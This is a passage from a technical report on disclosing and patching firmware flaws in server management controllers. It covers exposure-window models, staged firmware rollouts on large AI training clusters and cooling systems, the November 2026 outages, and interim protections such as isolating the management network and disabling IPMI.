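The choice depends largely on how likely the flaw is to stay secret. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 facilities have the same flaw. The brand that supplies 60 of them has a fix on day 0, and the brand that supplies the other 40 needs 120 days. Attackers can use the flaw 30 days after the first fix comes out, and every facility installs its fix on the day it arrives.

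With early release, the 40 facilities are exposed from day 30 to day 120, which makes 40 × 90 = 3,600 facility-days. With simultaneous release on day 120, there is no exposure if the secret holds. If it gets out and attackers can use the flaw from day 30, all 100 facilities are exposed, for 9,000 facility-days. The two policies are equally good when

9,000 × P(secret gets out) = 3,600,

which is a probability of 40%. Above that, early release is better. If 30 of the 40 slow-brand facilities respond to an early announcement by blocking access to their controllers, the exposure falls to 900 facility-days and the break-even probability to 10%.

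A supplier can also disclose in stages, naming the affected products and the protections on the first day and holding back the technical details until most brands have a fix. Eclypsium waited one week after AMI's release before publishing, when Asus, Gigabyte, NetApp and Siemens customers had no visible fix. A longer wait would have given those brands more time, but because the firmware was unencrypted, it might not have delayed a skilled attacker much.

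### How AI has changed the pace

Moore's 2026 project shows roughly how much firmware a small team can now examine. His team had AI models unpack the files, turn machine code back into a readable form and look for possible flaws. The models then tried to disprove each lead, and the team tested those they could not disprove in emulation or on physical servers. The team confirmed 123 findings in 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, whereas NVIDIA's earlier audit covered a single package. Of those findings, 23 were critical or high in severity, and the team drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors.

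In one month, the models processed 38 billion tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use. Half went to large-scale measurement, including the internet scans, 10% to drafting advisories and only 6% to developing exploits. An attacker who copied the method could skip the advisories and much of the measurement, and would need only one usable flaw.

The models were also often wrong. Moore's team recorded 396 failed experiments, and somebody had to check the results that held up. Suppliers that receive reports from such projects face similar work. Each confirmed flaw then has to follow the same path as the MegaRAC flaw, and a brand may get several at once. AI may also help the brands write and test fixes, but they still have to try each update on the actual boards. AI is therefore likely to speed up finding flaws more than fixing them, at least for firmware.

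AI also makes long embargoes riskier, because when a researcher finds a flaw with a common model, an attacker may find it independently in the same month. In Moore's comparison of eight models, all eight found the same half of the points his team was tracking. Flaws that only one model in eight can find are more likely to stay secret.

#### Time from disclosure to exploitation

Public reports give only a range for when attackers first exploited the MegaRAC flaw. Network World knew of no exploitation on 24 April 2025, 44 days after AMI's fix, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited 106 days after the fix. The first attack could have come earlier without anyone noticing. runZero repeats Eclypsium's warning that ordinary security software is likely to miss an attack on a controller.

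This was faster than an earlier case involving HPE's controllers. HPE fixed the flaw behind the iLOBleed attacks in 2017, and Moore dates the malware's presence on servers to about 2020. Too few attacks on management controllers are known to establish a trend or calculate a useful average. CyberCube describes a fall from "months to hours" for cyber risk in general, which indicates the direction of change for firmware but not the number of days.

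Government deadlines are also getting shorter. CISA allowed three weeks for the MegaRAC flaw, and its newer directive, BOD 26-04, introduces a three-day deadline, according to runZero. The middle brand in the MegaRAC case took about six weeks to produce a fix, so a three-day deadline for firmware will often mean blocking access first and installing the update later.

### Calculating the exposure window

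The exposure window is the time between a flaw becoming usable by attackers and the fix or another protection being in place. For a group of facilities, the simplest model assumes that a fixed share of those remaining install the fix in each period. (All the numbers in this part are illustrative.) Suppose attackers can use a flaw from day 0, the fix is available on the same day, and half of the remaining facilities install it every 30 days. With 200 affected facilities, the number still exposed after t days is

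200 × 0.5^(t ÷ 30).

That leaves 100 facilities exposed after 30 days, 50 after 60 and 25 after 90. The average facility is exposed for about 43 days. The number still exposed doesn't fall below one until about day 230.

The model also shows that more facilities are exposed when attackers work faster, even if operators patch at the same speed. If attackers need 45 days after the fix comes out to develop a working exploit, 71 facilities are still unpatched when they finish, compared with 195 if they need only one day.

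#### Why the real tail is longer

The calculation assumes that every facility can get the fix on day 0. The next table divides the same 200 facilities among four server brands, with release delays similar to those in the MegaRAC case. Once a brand releases its fix, half of its customers that still lack it install it every 30 days, as before.

| Facilities (illustrative) | Fix available | Exposed on day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 | Day 360 |
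|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Day 0 | 40 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | Day 40 | 60 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | Day 140 | 40 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| 20 | Never | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All 200 | | 160 | 89 | 39 | 20 |
| All 200, if every brand had the fix on day 0 | Day 0 | 100 | 25 | 3 | 0 |

After 90 days, 89 facilities are exposed instead of 25, although no operator responds more slowly. Most of the 89 belong to the two groups that have no update to install. These facilities can end their exposure only by blocking access to the equipment or removing it, so a warning that just tells them to update does not help them.

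Operators also install fixes at different speeds. Suppose the fix is available to all 200 facilities on day 0. Half belong to fast operators, and the number of these still exposed halves every 10 days. The other half belong to slow operators, and the number of these still exposed halves every 90 days. After 30 days, 92 facilities are exposed, slightly fewer than the 100 in the simple model. After 90 days, 50 are exposed, twice as many as in the simple model, and nearly all of them belong to slow operators. An analyst who measured only the first month would expect the number of exposed facilities to fall much faster than it does. It's safer to measure at least twice and check whether the share of remaining facilities that install the fix is falling.

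A facility also stays on the list until it has dealt with its last affected device, which may be a storage appliance or a server that was off during the update. Some operators have reason to wait, because updating a controller takes the device out of service.

The number can rise again. Eclypsium warns that new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware, so a site that finished its updates in May may become exposed in June when it installs another row of servers.

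## Installing a fix on a running AI cluster

Operators have to install fixes on servers that are already in use. A firmware update usually needs a restart, and restarting one server can stop a training job that runs on thousands. Operators therefore update large clusters in batches, and the last servers can stay exposed for days after the first ones are patched.

### Why one server can hold up the rest

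In a large training job, each GPU works on part of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others before the next step. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that in most systems, every GPU has to be working for the job to continue. If one fails, all of them restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the job. They also have to reconnect to each other, which took about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs at Meta, where most of the team works.

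A slow server also delays the others, because they wait for it at every step. *MCCL* (2026) cites a figure that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, long enough to affect thousands of steps. Sometimes a job stops without an alert, and *Mycroft* (2025) notes that the GPUs may then sit idle until someone notices.

An outdated server can delay a job if its software has to match the other servers'. Meta's account of how it maintains its AI clusters (2024) gives the example of a new version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, which may need a new driver on every server. Old management controller firmware is less likely to affect training, so a server may run normally for months without anyone noticing that it missed a security update.

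### The update in order

1. Check compatibility. The new firmware has to work with the cluster's drivers, network cards and switches. It also has to work alongside the old firmware, because both will be running until the last batch is done. Meta updates 50 different components on its AI servers, so there are many combinations to check. According to ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), firmware inconsistencies still emerged in production on a Meta cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs.
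2. Test on a few servers. The test group should include every hardware model in the cluster and run a real training job at full load.
3. Save the training job. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that checkpoints are very large and that saving them often slows training, so operators save only at intervals. A sudden failure loses all the work since the last checkpoint. Before a planned stop, the operator can save a fresh one and lose only the time it takes to restart.
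4. Remove the servers from service. The scheduling software stops giving them work, and spare servers take their place if the operator has any.
5. Install the update. Meta applies every update that is due during the same visit, which saves restarts. The drawback is that staff may not know which update caused a new fault.
6. Verify the installed version, preferably by attestation, and check that the update hasn't reset any security settings.
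7. Run a health check, then return the servers to service. Meta developed deep health checks with NVIDIA for this purpose, according to the engineering conference @Scale.
8. Watch for faults, including wrong results. In one Meta job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers, and some of those investigations took days.
9. Keep a way back. Staff need the old firmware file and a tested method of reinstalling it. But the old version still has the flaw, so a server that goes back to it needs another protection. Once the rollout is finished, the operator can turn on any setting that blocks older versions.

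### Choosing the batch size

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 servers, and the operator updates 200 at a time in batches that take two hours. (The numbers in this part are illustrative unless a source comes with them.) The whole update takes

10,000 ÷ 200 × 2 = 100 hours,

or just over four days of continuous work. That is longer than the three days that CISA's newest directive allows US federal agencies for some flaws. If 0.5% of the updates fail and leave a server that staff have to repair by hand, there will be 50 repairs, or about one per batch. A technician who needs two hours for each repair can only just keep up.

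Updating servers in larger batches is faster, but it takes more capacity out of service and puts more servers at risk from a bad update. The next table assumes that one training job uses the whole cluster and pauses for 10 minutes whenever the operator swaps one batch for the next. Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to 10 minutes in a job of about this size.

| Servers per batch (illustrative) | Batches | Total time | Capacity out at once | Time the whole job is paused | Repairs per batch |
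|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 400 hours | 0.5% | 33 hours | 0.25 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 hours | 2% | 8 hours | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 hours | 10% | 1.7 hours | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 hours | 100% | 2.2 hours | 50 |

The updates take 20,000 server-hours however the servers are batched, but the time lost to pauses depends on the batch size. With batches of 200, the other 9,800 servers stand idle for a total of about 82,000 server-hours, four times as many as the updates take. Meta weighs the same trade-off when it chooses how much capacity to take out of service at once. Smaller batches need less spare capacity but interrupt more jobs.

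Updating everything at once is riskier than its low figure in the table suggests, though Meta says that smaller operators can often do it. If the update disables every server that receives it, the operator loses the whole cluster instead of 200 servers. Even without such a defect, 50 servers would need repair at the same time, and any service that depends on the cluster would be down for at least two hours.

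The operator can get much of the speed of large batches and the safety of small ones by starting small. It could update 10 servers and watch them for a day, do the same with 190 more, and then update the other 9,800 in ten batches of 980. The 12 batches take 24 hours of work, and the two days of watching bring the total to 72 hours. This is faster than using equal batches of 200, but nearly 10% of the cluster is out of service during each of the later batches.

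A small test group will usually reveal a defect that affects most servers, but it can easily miss a rare one. If an update disables one server in 200, the chance of seeing a failure in a group of ten is about 5% (1 − 0.995¹⁰). After 200 servers, it is 63%. The operator therefore has to keep counting failures throughout the rollout and decide in advance how many are acceptable.

If one failure is expected in each batch of 200, a rule that stopped the rollout at four failures would be too strict, because chance alone would trigger it at least once in about 61% of normal rollouts. A limit of six would cause a false alarm in only about 3%. If a defect raised the failure rate from 0.5% to 5%, a limit of six would have a 94% chance of stopping the rollout in the first affected batch. These figures assume that failures are independent, which may not be true of servers in the same rack. Meta's system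 automatically withdraws updates that keep failing, and stops the rollout if it has used up the spare capacity set aside for maintenance or failures.

### Operators' data on interruptions

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 model is the best-known record of a large training job. The job used 16,384 GPUs, a small number by current standards. TweakTown reports that the team counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, including 47 planned stops for automated maintenance. That is almost one planned stop a day and an unexpected one about every three hours.

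| Operator and job | GPUs | Interruptions or failures | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, 54 days | 16,384 | 47 planned and 419 unexpected interruptions | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | 38,236 explicit and 5,948 less obvious failures | 97% |
| Meta, recurring job described in 2026 | About 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 95–97% |
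| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs, described in 2026 | About 100,000 | A failure every 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with a new design |

The ByteDance figures come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). They count component and software failures, many of which may not have stopped the job, so they don't show that ByteDance's cluster was less reliable than Meta's.

In the job with 32,000 GPUs, host maintenance caused 42 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified, or 6.2%. They describe all 678 as unexpected, so this figure isn't comparable with the 47 planned stops in 2024. In the same data, a firmware bug made some solid-state drives stop accepting new data. An operator with such drives has to update them to keep the cluster running, whatever the security risk. None of these sources gives a failure rate for firmware updates, so an operator has to measure its own.

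These interruptions also give operators a chance to install updates. At Meta's rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day, a job on 10,000 servers would stop about 23 times a day, or roughly once an hour. If the operator waited for one of these stops before swapping each batch of 200, the update would add almost no pauses. Each batch would take about three hours instead of two, so the rollout would last about 150 hours instead of 100. That delay is reasonable for a minor flaw, but not for one that attackers are already using.

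At larger scales, pausing the whole job takes up too much training time. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers found that a 10-minute recovery every 18 minutes left only 8 minutes for training. Their new design divides the GPUs into groups that each hold a copy of the model and train on different data. When a server fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. This cut the pause to 3 minutes. The tests covered failures, not planned updates, but an operator could probably use the same design to update one group at a time. In the 10,000-server example, a 3-minute pause would cut the total pause time for 50 batches from about 8 hours to 2.5.

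### Power and cooling controllers

A restart that takes a server offline for a few minutes can be dangerous on a coolant distribution unit (CDU), because chips on cold plates can overheat within seconds if the coolant stops. Before updating a CDU, the operator has to find out whether its pumps keep running while the controller restarts, and test this on a unit that isn't cooling any working servers. If the pumps stop, or the supplier doesn't know whether they will, the update has to wait for planned maintenance.

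Spare units let staff update without a shutdown, but the hall has less protection during each update. If a hall needs three CDUs and has four, a fault in any of the other three while one is being updated would reduce cooling. Staff should therefore update one unit at a time, with an engineer beside the manual controls, and run the updated unit under load before starting the next. With one maintenance session a month, for example, the hall would take four months to finish, compared with four days for the servers in the earlier example.

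The hardware owner can shorten this by grouping its servers into batches according to which CDU cools them. If one CDU serves a row of racks, the landlord can update the CDU while that row's servers are already out of service. The two companies need to agree on this, since the landlord may otherwise not know when the servers are idle.

UPS units need similar care. A network card in a UPS can often restart without affecting the electricity supply, but the operator should ask the supplier to confirm this for the exact model. A failed update to the controller that runs the UPS, however, could cut power to the servers. If two UPS systems supply the same servers, staff should update one and check it fully before starting on the other. For equipment that can't be updated for months, the temporary protections below matter more than the speed of the rollout.

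### The outages of November 2026

Several large technology outages in November 2026 drew attention to the risks of updates and maintenance. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists disruptions at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) also reports no sign of state-sponsored activity. A breach of an unclassified CIA system, reported the same month, was an attack but was separate from the outages.

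The publicly known causes differed. Apple blamed an internal update, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and the FAA had a network malfunction. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patching, saying that some systems did "not come back up" after updates for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The NSA itself described only a temporary decline in performance during scheduled maintenance and didn't name PHP as the cause, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026).

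Officials expect more updates, and so more opportunities for mistakes. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Clayton told a congressional hearing the rate of patching was increasing. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, wanted companies to warn customers before a major upgrade. Landlords of AI data centres could likewise warn tenants before updating cooling controllers.

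#### What happened at Microsoft

Microsoft has published the most detailed account, which shows the limits of staged installation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the company installed the faulty update on its network gateway servers in July. The update passed load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was less severe.

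Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes three conditions that together triggered the defect on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the gateways that handled email, and North American use was at its peak. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to others, which then failed in the same way. The preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the total, to an unrelated issue from the day before rather than to planned maintenance.

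Microsoft couldn't fix this quickly with its normal methods of reversing an update, because the defect was already months old, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour. Watching a few servers, even for a month, wouldn't have revealed the problem. A load test on the newest machines, with some capacity removed, would have been more likely to reveal it. An AI operator that serves users could run the same kind of test before it takes 10% of its servers out for maintenance.

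None of the reports says that an AI training cluster failed in these outages, and Microsoft said that AI didn't cause its own. The outages are still useful examples because AI clusters also depend on many identical servers and on spare capacity that maintenance can use up.

### Fast or staged installation

Operators have more reason to install fixes quickly than they did a few years ago. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use AI models to identify flaws from their published fixes. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor they interviewed, said AI was better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. An operator that takes a month to roll out a fix gives attackers time to exploit the flaw.

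But a bad update can do as much harm as an attack, and it can reach every server at once. The outages at Apple and Microsoft show that even companies with large engineering teams release faulty updates. A simple calculation helps to compare the risks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an update will disable the whole cluster for five days if the operator installs it everywhere at once. The expected loss is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 days. A staged rollout would avoid this loss but leave some servers exposed for three more days, and a successful attack in that time would stop the cluster for 20 days. The two options are equally costly when

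20 × P(successful attack) = 0.05,

which is a probability of 0.25%. Above that, fast installation is better. If a temporary protection blocks 90% of attacks, the operator can accept a risk ten times as high, 2.5% before the protection, and still do better with stages. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

The calculation is biased towards staged installation because it assumes that the first batches reveal the defect. It also leaves out model theft, which the operator can't undo by restarting servers. For most firmware flaws, the best order is probably to block access within hours, test the fix on a few servers the same day, and then install it in batches that grow quickly. If attackers are already using the flaw and the operator can't block access, it makes sense to skip most of the waiting. Meta keeps "emergency trains" for urgent updates that can't wait for its normal cycle.

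### Protections for the time before a fix

Operators can apply most temporary protections without stopping a training job, because the management controller is separate from the server's processors. Each protection blocks a particular step in an exploit chain, so the operator has to know which step the attacker needs. The table combines advice from NVIDIA and runZero with a priority list from Moore.

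| Protection | Link it breaks | What it doesn't stop | Cost in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the management network and allow access only from approved addresses | The path from the internet or office network to the controller | An attacker already on the management network or inside a server | Staff and contractors have to use a gateway, which must keep working during an outage |
| Turn off IPMI | Flaws in IPMI and the password data it gives out | Flaws in Redfish or the web interface | Older monitoring tools and scripts stop working |
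| Give every controller a unique username and password | The step from one stolen password to other controllers | A flaw that bypasses the login | Staff need a reliable password store and a way in if it fails |
| Restrict the server's access to its own controller | The step from a rented or compromised server to its controller | An attack over the management network | Some monitoring and update tools stop working |
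| Put each controller on its own network segment | The step from one compromised controller to the next | The first break-in | Thousands of segments to configure and maintain |

Isolating the network is usually the quickest protection, because one firewall change can cover thousands of controllers. But it isn't enough for some flaws, such as the 2025 MegaRAC flaw, where a site that rented out whole servers also had to close the path from each server to its controller. For controllers that share the server's ordinary network port, Moore recommends a dedicated port, but that may require new cables and switches.

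Turning off IPMI is first on Moore's list. This could be a large job, since 72,996 of the 130,448 hosts in the company sample (56%) still responded to IPMI requests. On the internet, 7,614 hosts accepted an IPMI login with no username. Operators can correct that setting, but they have to turn IPMI off or block access to it to stop it from giving out password data. An operator should look for tools that depend on IPMI before turning it off everywhere, and might start with one batch of servers. If a power-monitoring tool loses contact with its servers, staff may not notice a fault until the servers stop.

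Unique credentials limit the damage from a break-in, because a password stolen from one controller won't work on the others. Moore advises making the username unique as well, because an attacker needs a valid username to get password data from some controllers.

The path from a server to its own controller is the easiest to forget, because it doesn't cross the network. At a site that rents out whole servers, blocking the path in the operating system won't help, because the customer controls the operating system. The operator has to close the path on the controller itself, if the product has a setting for that. Some update tools need this path, so staff may have to reopen it to install the fix, then check that it is closed before the next customer uses the server.

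Monitoring can shorten an attack, although it doesn't block any of the attack's steps. Security software on a server is likely to miss an attack on the server's controller, so NVIDIA's advice to log the controllers' own events is worth following. Operators can then look for unexpected logins or changes to firmware and settings. During a rollout, staff have to distinguish these from the thousands of changes they are making themselves, which is easier if they compare each alert with the list of servers in the current batch.
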